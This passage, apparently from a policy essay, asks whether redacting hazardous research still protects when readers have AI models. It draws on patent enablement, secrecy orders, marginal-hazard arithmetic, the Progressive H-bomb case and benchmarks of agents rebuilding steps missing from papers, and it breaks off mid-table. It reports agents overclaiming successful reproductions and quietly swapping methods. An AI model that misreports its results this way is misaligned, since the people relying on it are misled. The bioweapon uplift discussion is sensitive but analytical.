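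The table applies the eight factors from the court's decision in the order listed in the Japan Patent Office's *Trilateral Project 24.1-Biotechnology 066*.

| Factor | Unaided reader | Reader with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of experimentation | Up to 200 test loaves | Eight test loaves |
| Guidance in the text | Almost none on baking | The same |
| Working examples | None | The same |
| Nature of the invention | A food that is cheap but slow to test | The same |
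| State of the prior art | Scattered studies of similar doughs | The same studies, but easier to find and combine |
| Skill of people in the field | An ordinary product developer | The same developer, perhaps with a model's abilities added |
| Predictability | Low, because small changes spoil the loaf | Higher, if the model's suggestions usually work |
| Breadth of the claims | One recipe | The same |

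The application is probably not enabling for an unaided reader. The baker could argue that test baking is routine, and *Wands* allows a good deal of routine work, but 200 week-long tests with no guidance would be a lot to ask. With a model, a reader of the same application needs only a single week with eight loaves on a shelf, which any bakery would consider ordinary.

The baker could still lose. A competitor could object that the useful guidance came from the model, not the patent, and that the public should not grant exclusive rights in return for it. The baker could answer that inventors have always relied on readers to supply some of what a patent leaves out, as the sawmill owner did. The outcome would depend on whether the law assumes that the skilled person has access to a model.

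Enablement would also depend on how reliable the model was. If all eight suggestions had failed, the reader would have spent a week and still had 192 combinations to try. A court can infer very little from one lucky suggestion about whether ordinary readers would succeed.

### Does the skilled person have a model?

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) put this question to the public in its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to WilmerHale's *USPTO Requests Comments Regarding AI's Impact* (2024), the request's fifteen questions covered prior art (the public knowledge that examiners judge an invention against), the knowledge of the skilled person, and the decisions that depend on both. The office asked how a skilled person's access to AI should affect enablement, including the *Wands* factors. It also asked how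 to handle a model trained on recent information when examiners have to judge what people knew at an earlier date.

The USPTO's *Impact of the Proliferation of AI on Prior Art and PHOSITA* (2024) asked for comments and announced a public listening session for July 2024, but it did not change the test. (PHOSITA means a person having ordinary skill in the art.) In November 2025 the office revised its guidance on a related question, who counts as an inventor when AI helps. The revised guidance treats AI systems as tools that people use, comparable to laboratory equipment. That fits the idea of a skilled person who has AI tools, since courts already assume that such a person has ordinary equipment, but the guidance concerns inventors and does not settle what readers can do.

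Applicants have mixed interests in whether the hypothetical skilled person is assumed to have an AI model, because the same standard applies to several questions. Jones Day's *USPTO Announces Request for Comments* (2024) lists enablement and obviousness among them. An invention is obvious, and so unpatentable, if the skilled person could readily have arrived at it from what was already known. Giving this person a model makes enablement easier to satisfy, because the reader can fill larger gaps, but it also makes more inventions obvious. If an applicant argues that any developer with a model could work out how to make the invention, a competitor may use the same reasoning to argue that it was obvious.

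Legal scholars have mostly debated obviousness. Ryan Abbott, in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), argued that once inventive software becomes standard in a field, the skilled person should be someone who uses it, or even the software itself. He thought that as the software improved, more and more inventions would become obvious, until perhaps few could qualify for a patent. Dan Burk, in *AI Patents and the Self-Assembling Machine* (2021), doubted predictions that AI would overturn patent law and thought existing doctrine could handle it.

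For enablement, the case for counting AI tools seems fairly strong in fields where most people use them, because a hypothetical skilled person without them would be less capable than the real workers that person is supposed to represent. But a skilled person with "AI" is a vague standard. Two models may answer the same question differently, one model may give different answers when asked twice, and some workers have better models than others. A court would have to decide which model the ordinary worker had on a particular date and how often its answers were right.

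*Amgen* shows how quickly assumptions about a field can become outdated. Amgen's expert testified that scientists could not yet translate an antibody's sequence into a known three-dimensional structure, and that somebody would eventually win a Nobel Prize for doing so. The Supreme Court quoted this testimony in May 2023. In October 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures with AI.

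Better structure prediction would not necessarily have saved Amgen's claims. Predicting an antibody's shape is easier than predicting whether it will block a particular protein, and courts judge enablement by what skilled readers could do when the inventor applied for the patent. But a model that could reliably identify working antibodies from their sequences would make what the Court called "research assignments" closer to instructions.

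### Where the comparison with hazard breaks down

Enablement would be an unreliable test for hazardous papers. Treating a text as dangerous if it would enable a skilled person, and as safe otherwise, would go wrong in several ways, mostly by making texts look safer than they are.

A patent must enable everything it claims, but a person who wants to cause harm needs only one version that works. Sanofi, which challenged Amgen's patents, conceded that they enabled the 26 antibodies with listed sequences. Anyone who wanted one of those 26 had enough information to make it. The claims failed because they also covered many other antibodies, and 26 examples were far too few to justify owning them all.

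If a baker claimed every gluten-free bread that stays soft for a week, describing one good baking method would fall far short of enabling the claim. But that method would be enough for a rival who wanted to sell one soft loaf. A court's finding that a text is not enabling is therefore no evidence that the text is safe to publish.

The skilled person is also a poor proxy for a dangerous reader. A patent is granted in exchange for teaching the public, so it makes sense to require that people of ordinary skill, not just a brilliant few, can follow it. But a hazardous paper may attract readers with far more skill, such as the staff of a state weapons programme, or readers with far less skill who have an AI model. The enablement test is of little use for judging what this second group could do, since under *Wands* a text can assume knowledge of techniques that a beginner has not learned.

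What counts as "undue" also depends on how much effort people in an industry would consider commercially reasonable, and a determined group might accept far more. Two hundred failed loaves would discourage most bakeries, but perhaps not someone who badly wanted the recipe and didn't need to make a profit.

Examiners judge whether the text was enabling when the inventor filed it. The USPTO's *Specification Must Be Enabling as of the Filing Date* notes that a disclosure that would have failed if filed in January 1990 might have been enabling if filed in January 1996, because the field had advanced. An inventor who filed in 1990 cannot rely on that advance. This rule prevents people from claiming inventions that they could not yet teach anyone to make.

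The relevant date for judging hazard keeps moving. The inadequate text of 1990 was still in the library in 1996, when its readers could do more with it. How far present models can fill the gaps in such a text cannot be determined from patent doctrine and has to be tested by experiment.

Some of the method is still worth borrowing. If reviewers had to write down the assumed reader, that reader's tools and the date, others could at least challenge their judgement. Most of the *Wands* factors would carry over, including how much trial and error remains, how predictable the field is, and whether the text contains a working example. Instead of considering the breadth of the claims, reviewers would ask whether the reader could get any harmful version to work. They would also need to set a date after which their answer no longer holds.

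Patent disputes also produce evidence that redaction decisions rarely have. In *Wands*, the inventors had to account for every cell line they had produced, including the failures, and both sides argued over the numbers. The experts who judged that the missing details in the redacted H5N1 papers would be easy to fill in did not have to produce comparable evidence.

### Secrecy orders

Enablement requires an inventor who wants to patent a weapon to explain to the public, enemies included, how to make it. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) traces the first American secrecy orders, in the First World War, to this danger. In the Second World War, the patent office issued orders covering more than 11,000 applications, according to *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2019). The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the system permanent in peacetime.

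Staff at the patent office compare new applications with a list of sensitive subjects and send any that match to the relevant government agency. If the agency decides that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the office imposes a secrecy order and withholds the patent. The inventor and anyone else who knows of the invention must keep it secret. People who break an order risk a fine, prison and the loss of their patent rights. The office must renew each order every year in peacetime. An inventor can petition to have an order lifted, but often doesn't know what prompted it.

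The current list of subjects is classified. Nestor describes a 1971 version that included chemical warfare agents but also solar generators and inflatable boats. The agencies' standard concerns the effect of disclosure but does not specify whose abilities to assume when judging that effect, so it has the same gap as the dual-use definitions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* publishes the patent office's counts of secrecy orders. At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 orders were in effect. The office imposed 356 new ones that year, up from 125 the year before and 45 in 2020, and rescinded 40. The video *Your patent sucks* gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025.

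These numbers are small compared with the number of patent applications. Squires (2026), the office's director, told Congress that it received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2% more than the year before, so there was roughly one new secrecy order for every 1,300 applications in 2024. Most orders concern inventions by the government or its contractors. The office imposed 25 orders on private inventors in 2023, none in 2024 and, according to the video, 18 in 2025.

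According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, the mildest of these orders prohibit only export and allow other disclosures for legitimate business, while the strictest treat the application as classified. Of the 356 new orders in 2024, 145 were of the export-control type.

When a patent application is under a secrecy order, the patent office withholds all of it, so outsiders may not know that the invention exists. Patent law has no real equivalent of the redacted paper, because the public gets either an enabling text or nothing until the government lifts the order.

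A secrecy order can still come too late, because an inventor may have described the device at a conference or posted it online months before anyone at the patent office reads the application. US law gives inventors a year after first disclosing an invention to apply for a patent, and Nestor argues that a 2013 change in the law widened the exceptions that protect such early disclosures. An order also cannot stop someone in another country from inventing the same thing independently, and capable models may make that easier.

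De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?*, matched inventions under secrecy orders with similar inventions that were not. They found that the secret inventions led to far fewer follow-on inventions, measured by patent citations and by the similarity of later patents' texts. In the published version, they add that the shortfall continued after the government lifted the orders, and call this a "lost generation of inventions".

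Citations alone would be weak evidence, because nobody can cite a document they have never seen. The similarity of later texts is a better measure, and it suggests that other inventors did not simply work out the missing inventions themselves. This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to keep a method from attackers, but those inventors lacked both the idea and the method, while readers of a redacted paper already have the idea.

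## Marginal hazard: what a publication adds to what readers could already do

The marginal hazard of a publication is the harm it makes more likely, given what its readers could already do without it. This differs from enablement, which concerns whether a text is enough to work from. Even complete instructions add little danger if everyone who might misuse them already had another copy.

A text's marginal hazard can differ a lot from how alarming it looks. A vivid magazine feature on burglary may repeat what burglars already know, while a dull appendix may contain a measurement that nobody else has published. A reviewer who judges by subject matter will worry about the feature instead of the appendix.

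Measuring marginal hazard requires a comparison with people who lack the publication, or the tool. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes an early exercise in which small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers who ran it concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. But no group tried the same task with only the internet, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots had contributed. Researchers at RAND later gave some of their 45 participants the internet and others the internet plus a language model. The plans made with a model did not score significantly higher. Such a small study could have missed a moderate effect, and the models it tested are long out of date, but its design was much better because it included an internet-only group.

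Researchers call the measured gain from using an AI model "uplift". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applied the same reasoning to AI models that anyone can download, and found too little research to say how much risk they added beyond that of existing technology. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

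### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

A publication may also help people prevent harm, so its net effect depends on whether it does more to prevent harm or to cause it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide this. The paper is about AI research and followed OpenAI's decision to hold back the larger versions of its GPT-2 language model, but its framework fits other fields too. The framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of open science, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to publish.

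Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have worked out its contents anyway or learned them from other attackers. They also gain little if they never come across the paper, cannot understand it, or lack whatever else the harmful act requires. The people who gain most are therefore those who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and redaction is aimed at much the same people.

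A publication adds to what readers can do only if they are skilled enough to apply it but not skilled enough to do without it. This range of skill depends on what the authors release. A new insight matters most to highly skilled readers who could nearly have reached it themselves. Working code matters most to less skilled readers, since an expert could write it from the paper. AI help probably lowers both ends of the range, because less skilled people can apply a paper and more people can do without it. Whether the range grows or shrinks depends on which end falls further.

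Defenders also have to absorb and apply what they read. In addition, an effective remedy has to exist, someone has to find it, and it has to reach everyone at risk. A software company can often send a fix to its users over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many hotels and apartment buildings use. He knew of no completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, which would have meant changing locks building by building. At the other extreme from software, knowing how to enrich uranium does not help anyone build a better shelter against nuclear weapons.

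AI models may help defenders find a remedy sooner, but they do much less to speed up replacing locks or manufacturing a vaccine. When distributing the remedy is the slow part, better AI readers will probably favour attackers, unless the attack also has a slow physical stage.

The framework has no units or weights. Two reviewers could fill it in honestly and still disagree, much as NSABB's members did over H5N1.

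### How much does a missing step protect?

A simple calculation shows how strongly redaction depends on the reader. Suppose a reader with the full text of a procedure succeeds with probability *p*. The author omits *n* steps, and the reader recovers each one with probability *r*. With the redacted text, the reader's chance of success is

*p* × *r*ⁿ

When three steps are missing, redaction cuts the chance of success by 97% if *r* is 0.3 (*r*³ = 0.027), but by only 27% if *r* is 0.9 (*r*³ ≈ 0.73).

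The ability to check guesses can matter as much as skill at guessing. Suppose a reader guesses a step correctly only 30% of the time but can test up to ten guesses per step. All ten fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The reader therefore recovers all three steps about 92% of the time, more often than a good guesser who gets one try, and redaction cuts success by only about 8%.

These figures assume that recovering one step doesn't make recovering another more likely, that each guess is independent of the others, and that *r* is unrelated to *p*. None of these assumptions is very realistic, and some of the resulting errors raise the figures while others lower them.

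- The same piece of knowledge may supply all three steps. A reader with *r* at 0.3 would then recover everything 30% of the time, and redaction would cut success by 70% instead of 97%.
- An AI model that is wrong for a systematic reason may repeat its mistake. In the worst case ten guesses are worth no more than one, and the cut returns to 97%.
- The reader may be able to test only the finished result. All three guesses then have to be right at once, which happens 2.7% of the time. Ten attempts at the whole procedure find the right combination about 24% of the time, a cut of 76% instead of 8%.
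- Skill at filling gaps may go with skill at everything else. Suppose half the readers have *p* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.9, while the other half have *r* at 0.1 and could not succeed even with the full text. The average *r* is 0.5, which suggests a cut of nearly 88%. The real cut is 27%, because redaction mostly stops people who would have failed anyway.

An AI model could weaken the link between *p* and *r* by giving a beginner an expert's ability to fill gaps without an expert's hands-on skill.

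Professional AI risk modelers have similar trouble. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the interdependence of parts of a risk among the things current methods do not capture well. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical frequencies, case studies and expert review to estimate every parameter for a world without language models, then estimates what the models add. Nobody has comparable records for redacted methods, so the numbers here are illustrations.

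### What better readers do to the paper's own contribution

The calculation also needs a baseline. Suppose the procedure has ten steps, and a reader without the paper would have to work out all ten, each with probability *r* of success. If *p* is 10%, 1,000 attempts produce roughly these numbers of successes.

| Reader | No paper | Redacted paper | Full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers 30% of steps, one guess each | 0 | 3 | 100 |
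| Recovers 90% of steps, one guess each | 35 | 73 | 100 |
| Guesses right 30% of the time, ten checked guesses per step | 75 | 92 | 100 |

Redaction prevents 97 successes in the first row, 27 in the second and 8 in the third. Full publication also adds fewer successes as readers improve, falling from 100 to 65 to 25. Better AI models can therefore weaken both the case for redacting a paper and the case for worrying about it. The drop in what the paper adds is not very reassuring, since readers in the last row would have had 75 successes without it.

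The redacted paper adds 3 successes in the first row, 38 in the second and 17 in the third. Weak readers can rarely fill in what was removed and very strong readers hardly need the paper, so on these assumptions it adds the most hazard when its readers are good at filling gaps but still fail fairly often over ten steps.

Unpublished data, such as the botulinum sequence, are an exception. Their *r* stays near zero however capable the reader is, so publishing them adds nearly all of the hazard.

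Every number in the table is proportional to *p*. If physical obstacles such as equipment and hands-on skill hold *p* at 0.1%, then 1,000 attempts with the full text produce one success on average, and publishing or redacting the paper can change that average by at most one. A low *p* is a reason to consider what else a reader would need before debating whether to redact a paragraph. It does not always justify publishing, because a single success might be catastrophic, and *p* could rise if AI models become good at helping people with the physical work.

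### Small additions that add up

Judging each publication by its marginal hazard can lead to serious mistakes over a series of papers. Suppose ten papers each reveal one step of the ten-step procedure, and *r* is 0.3. The first raises a reader's chance of success from about six millionths of *p* to about twenty millionths. The last raises it from 30% of *p* to all of it. A reviewer who considered each paper alone would approve the early ones and blame the last, although readers needed all ten to reach *p*.

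The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the same danger in AI releases as a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small increases in risk add up to a large one. Marginal risk also depends heavily on the baseline, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that AI developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six companies' safety policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Such a policy could let a company relax its precautions because a rival had weaker ones.

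Editors who compare a paper only with what readers can already do using today's AI models may find almost any single paper harmless, and so miss how much readers' capabilities have grown overall. Comparing the paper with what readers could do in, say, 2022 as well would reveal that growth, but it would not show whether withholding the paper now would achieve anything.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore the arguments that another group will soon publish the same thing and that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. Researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They also recommend judging a line of research by where it is likely to lead, because later work often removes the weakness that made an early result seem harmless.

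Their rule addresses a real problem. If every group thinks others will publish anyway, as Joliot's team did about fission in 1939, nobody holds back. But an author who follows the rule alone may give up the benefits of publishing and prevent nothing. The rule makes most sense where a field can coordinate, as American physicists did through Breit's committee in 1940. For a lone author deciding whether to publish a method already in ten textbooks, the ordinary marginal comparison seems better.

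### What a delay is worth

The calculation assumes that readers either recover a redacted step or never do. Given enough time, capable readers may recover most steps, so the value of redaction depends on what happens before they do.

Suppose defenders need 12 months to prepare a remedy, and in each month attackers have a 2% chance of reconstructing the redacted method. The remedy arrives first 78% of the time. If AI models raise the monthly chance to 20%, the remedy arrives first only 7% of the time. If the same models also help defenders finish in two months, that figure rises to 64%. A redaction that is certain to fail eventually can still be useful, but someone has to be working on the defence, and the authors need some idea of how long that work will take.

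If no defence is coming, withholding a method only postpones the harm, though postponement can still have some value. In 1979, a federal judge gave particular weight to the value of delay in a case about the hydrogen bomb, even though there was no good defence to wait for.

### Public facts in a new combination

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, an American magazine, on how hydrogen bombs work. He said everything in it came from unclassified sources. The editors sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that parts were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued.

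In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the government argued in a Wisconsin district court that it could censor even public information if, when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate and irreparable harm. The defendants answered that any diligent person could find the material, and that other countries already had it or could get it. On March 26, Judge Robert Warren barred publication of the disputed passages. As far as he knew, no American court had stopped a publication in this way before.

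Much of Warren's reasoning concerned marginal hazard, though he did not use the term. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need a large industrial base and a team of able scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. In the terms used above, *p* was close to zero for nearly every reader. But he thought a medium-sized country might build a bomb sooner if the article helped it avoid blind alleys. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American success, so he doubted that the information was as easy to obtain as the defendants said. He answered the argument that other countries would eventually succeed by saying that time itself can be very important, and noted that Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons had come too late to affect the outcome of the war.

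Warren also thought that assembling public facts took skill. Morland had needed to recognise which facts were relevant, ask the right questions and make correct guesses. Public sources suggested several possible designs, and Warren found no correct description of the American type among them. The article's contribution was therefore partly selection, which could save readers the work of finding out which account was right. Warren also found that the article contained important concepts missing from the public record, so the case does not test assembly alone.

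The injunction did not contain the information for long. According to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of the First Amendment, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a private citizen, disclosed the secret. The government gave up, and the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records a dismissal on October 1. The magazine published the article in November.

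These events support the defendants' claim that determined outsiders could find the material. But by then everyone knew from the lawsuit that there was something to find, and the physicists' list of public sources was an attention hazard. The government had won a delay of about eight months, and no higher court ruled on whether it was entitled to one.

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson apply the case to language models. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classifies certain information about nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, even if someone works it out independently. Zhang and Henderson argue that an AI model that combined public sources into such information could be communicating restricted data, and that its developer might be liable. They also doubt that restricting information will remain the right tool if ordinary people have AI models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets,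 and suggest that governments may need to concentrate on the stages after someone has the information.

An AI model that can collect and sort scattered sources makes Morland's kind of skill less rare, so a published synthesis adds less than it would have in 1979. A publication that identifies the correct account is harder to replace, because a model may produce several plausible accounts without showing which is correct. The reader then needs a way to test them, which for a hydrogen bomb takes much of the industrial capacity whose absence Warren thought would stop most readers anyway.

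## How far models reconstruct steps missing from research papers

The value of redaction depends heavily on *r*, the chance that a reader recovers a missing step. Researchers can estimate *r* without using hazardous material, because papers in fields such as machine learning, astronomy and economics also leave out steps. An AI agent can try to reconstruct those steps on a computer, and researchers can then compare its work with the original.

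### Recall, inference and search

Suppose a paper about training an image classifier omits the learning rate, which controls how much the program adjusts itself after each batch of examples. A model might remember the number because the paper's code was in its training data. It might infer the number, since people who train such programs usually pick one of a few values. Or it might try ten values and keep the one that reproduces the accuracy in the paper.

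Authors can prevent a model from recalling a missing step by withholding one that was never public, and developers can try to prevent recall by filtering the model's training data. Neither measure stops a model from inferring the step from common knowledge in the field. A model can also search for the step by testing guesses, which requires a way to tell right guesses from wrong ones. A redacted paper often provides this because it still reports the result.

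A plain success rate doesn't separate the three routes. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tried to isolate recall. It asked agents to reproduce numerical results from 20 astrophysics papers, with the answers removed from the text. As a control, agents had to guess the results without running code. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored 22% with code and about 5% by guessing. o4-mini scored 14% with code and 7 to 8% by guessing, so guessing could account for about half of its score. A low guessing rate doesn't rule out recall, because a model that doesn't know the answer may still remember the paper's code and be able to write it out and run it.

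Researchers can test inference more cleanly with a paper that no model can have seen. They can isolate the effect of search by comparing one attempt with several, or agents that can run code with agents that cannot.

### Deleting code on purpose

Most replication tests use gaps that authors happened to leave, but Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) created gaps deliberately in *From Reproduction to Replication*. They took four machine-learning papers that others had already replicated and found 85 functions, averaging 26 lines of code, that the experiments needed to run. They deleted one to five functions at a time and gave an agent the remaining code, the paper without its numerical results, and the command that ran the experiment. The agent had to write the missing functions and get within 5% of the original results.

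The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded 36.5% of the time with one function missing and 9.6% with two. With five missing, most models were close to zero. If each gap were independent, as in the formula *p* × *r*ⁿ, a 36.5% success rate for one gap would imply about 13% for two, slightly above the observed 9.6%. But tasks with two missing functions also had more results to match, so the experiment does not show that the gaps made each other harder to fill.

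Kim and colleagues then repeated the test without the paper, leaving the agent only the remaining code. With one function missing, GPT-4o succeeded 34.1% of the time without the paper and 35.3% with it, so the written description of the method hardly helped. The surrounding code often revealed what the missing function had to do. With four functions missing, the agent without the paper failed every time. A single cut in an otherwise detailed text may therefore protect very little, because the reader can work out the missing piece from everything that has to fit around it. Several cuts remove some of those surroundings too. (Both the papers and the code were public, so recall may have contributed to all of these scores.)

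In the same experiment, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 35.3% to 48.2% when it had five attempts and the researchers counted the best one. Getting the full gain requires someone who can recognise the right attempt, and the model got only part of it when it judged its own attempts. Being able to run and debug code mattered more. GPT-4o succeeded 8.3% of the time when it had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, and 35.3% when it could choose what to run next.

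Agents' first attempts crashed 69% of the time. 29% of runs recovered and produced code that ran, but only 19% ended with code that was also correct. Crashes make some errors easy to detect, but a program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, so the pattern is more useful than the exact percentages.

### Rebuilding whole studies

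PaperBench, a 2025 test, is much harder. An agent receives one of 20 machine-learning papers and has to write all the code from scratch. It earns credit for each part under a detailed marking scheme that the papers' authors helped write. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* that the best agent in 2025 earned 21% of the marks, while people with machine-learning PhDs earned 41% in 48 hours.

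In Chen and colleagues' own tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 29%. Their system, in which several agents divide the work and share notes, scored 34% using GLM-5, a model with downloadable weights. GLM-5 scored only 23% in a simpler setup. A reader's *r* therefore depends on both the model and how the reader organises the work, so an editor who tests a redaction by asking a chatbot one question will probably underestimate *r*. Stronger models than GPT-5.5 have come out since.

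*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorted 100 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference by what their authors had released. The best agent reproduced the main result of 41% of the papers released with code, data and a trained model, 27% of those missing the trained model, and 15% of those missing the code. The groups contain different papers, so the fall from 41% to 15% may partly reflect other differences that make papers without code harder to reproduce. The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost. A long-running human effort cited in the paper reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without the original authors' code.

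The agents' failures were often avoidable. Unsuccessful runs used on average only 29% of the available computing time. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never compared any part of it with the numbers in the paper. Successful agents that had to rebuild something usually checked it against one of those numbers before running the full experiment. The two strongest agents skipped this check less often than the two weakest, so agents may skip it less as they improve.

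Agents also overestimated their own success. They claimed to have reproduced the result in 128 runs, but an independent AI grader confirmed only 73. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43 successes and had 10. A beginner who relied on that model would usually have believed a wrong reconstruction. Ye and colleagues similarly noted that their agents made procedural errors that experts could spot but other people might miss.

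Agents have done much better in the social sciences. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) chose 48 economics and political science papers whose results human reviewers had already reproduced. They gave agents each paper's original data and a description of its methods, but not its code, its results or the paper itself. For the three best agents, 85% to 91% of the estimated effects were in the same direction as in the original. For the best agent, more than 80% also fell within the original's usual margin of statistical error.

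This is probably partly because researchers in these fields analyse data in fairly standard ways, so an agent that fills a gap with the usual choice is often right. The scoring was also more forgiving, since an effect has only two directions. When agents went wrong, the cause was more often an incomplete description in the paper than a mistake by the agent.

Research papers normally leave out some of the details needed to reproduce them. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) checked 8,921 items that PaperBench's marking schemes require and found that the papers fully specified only 45% of them. Missing settings, such as learning rates, made up about a quarter of the gaps. The team then built fuller research packages that recorded settings, failed attempts and the reasons for decisions. Agents using these packages answered 94% of questions about the research correctly,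 compared with 72% for agents using the ordinary paper and code. But the rate of successful reproduction rose only from 57% to 64%. Either the agents had already been filling many of the gaps, or more information could not fix the problems that made them fail.

### Twelve ways to measure one galaxy

*Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied what AI agents do when a paper leaves them a choice. The researchers gave teams of agents 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*. One agent read the paper, others planned and wrote the analysis, and others checked it. The agents examined each paper in two rounds with different models, and a human expert reviewed the problems the agents found.

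For 11 of the 13 papers, an agent could not reproduce the published number from the public material without making at least one choice that the paper did not settle. Some papers omitted the version of a program or the boundaries used to group the data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that not every item on the list is a real gap. One item is whether "1,0243" might mean 1,024 cubed, where the 3 looks like a superscript that the text-extraction software flattened.

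The team examined a fourteenth paper, from *The Astrophysical Journal*, more closely. It describes old stars, poor in heavy elements, around the centre of the Milky Way, and gives their spatial extent as about 2.7 kiloparsecs (8,800 light years). Every run reproduced the main finding that these stars are concentrated towards the centre, but the runs did not reproduce the numbers. The paper's selection rule, for example, yielded nearly 30,000 stars, while the original analysis used 18,000 to 20,000.

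Wang and colleagues identified three choices that the paper left open: how to select the stars (three options), how to treat the part of the sky near the plane of the galaxy (two options), and how to handle a known bias in the distance measurements (two options). The team fixed the 12 resulting analyses in advance and ran them all before comparing any with the published figure. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and one was about 2.70.

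The matching analysis corrected the distance bias with a number given in the paper, a parallax correction of 0.02 milliarcseconds. Parallax is the tiny shift in a star's apparent position as the Earth goes round the Sun, and astronomers use it to calculate the star's distance. A star 8 kiloparsecs away has a parallax of only 0.125 milliarcseconds, so adding 0.02 moves it to about 6.9 kiloparsecs. The agents had read the number and could repeat it, but they did not realise that it mattered for the later calculation until they saw the 12 results.

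The agents were therefore better at searching than at inferring. They had to try the analysis with and without the correction, whereas an experienced astronomer would probably have applied it without being told. It is hard to know how far this applies to other agents, because the paper still has unfilled placeholders for the model names and number of runs, and the detailed case concerns only one quantity in one paper.

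### Why a matching result does not prove recovery of the method

An analysis can match the published number by luck. The original paper gives about 2.7 kiloparsecs, so anything from 2.65 to 2.75 would round to a match, and that interval covers about 7% of the range that the 12 analyses produced. If 12 wrong analyses landed at random across that range, the chance of at least one match would be about 60%. Real analyses are not random, but a match is still weaker evidence of a correct analysis when there are more attempts.

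Agents can also reach a result without following the paper's method. *Beyond Execution* (2026) audited 30 reproductions of well-known machine-learning work and found shortcuts or substitutions in 17. In one, the agent was supposed to test a system that looks up documents before answering. When the lookup failed, the system answered from the model's memory, so the experiment no longer measured what the lookup contributed. In another, the agent trained a language model on different tasks from the paper's.

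*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, notes that an agent that only wrote plausible code can leave behind the same files as one that reproduced a result. Of the systems it covers, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the logs and random starting values that would let an outsider check what happened.

For a scientist checking a paper, a right answer from the wrong method is a failure, but someone who only wants the outcome may not care how it was reached. Replication scores can therefore overstate how often a model recovers the paper's method while also missing other routes to the same outcome. Even a reconstruction that matches one published number may fail when someone tries to use it.

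### How much does a text narrow the possibilities?

*Quantifying the Reproducibility of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models* (Lin and Sie, 2026) directly tests how much of a method a paper's text conveys. It treats a model's attempts to reconstruct the method as a sample of all the methods that fit the text. The more the attempts differ, the more the text leaves unspecified.

Call the text *X* and the method *Y*. Lin and Sie sort the attempts into groups of similar methods, and *p*ₖ is the share of attempts that fall into group *k*. They measure the spread with Shannon entropy, in bits:

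*H*(*Y*|*X*) = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

Entropy is 0 when every attempt falls into one group and 3 when the attempts are spread evenly over eight. The information gained is the fall in entropy when the model receives more text. Because attempts can agree and still be wrong, Lin and Sie also measure how far they are from the original paper's method, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

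Their test case was a method for estimating the full spectrum of an icy body beyond Neptune from a few brightness measurements. Neither the unpublished paper describing the method nor its code was online, so the method could not have been in the models' training data. Lin was the paper's first author and could check the reconstructions against what the team had done. Two fairly small models, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b, each produced 200 reconstructions from the title, 200 from the title and abstract, and 200 from the title, abstract and methods section. The table gives the results when Lin and Sie grouped the reconstructions by the technical terms they contained.

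| Text the model received | DeepSeek: entropy | DeepSeek: distance from real method | gpt-oss: entropy | gpt-oss: distance from real method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 3.65 | 0.68 | 3.54 | 0.71 |
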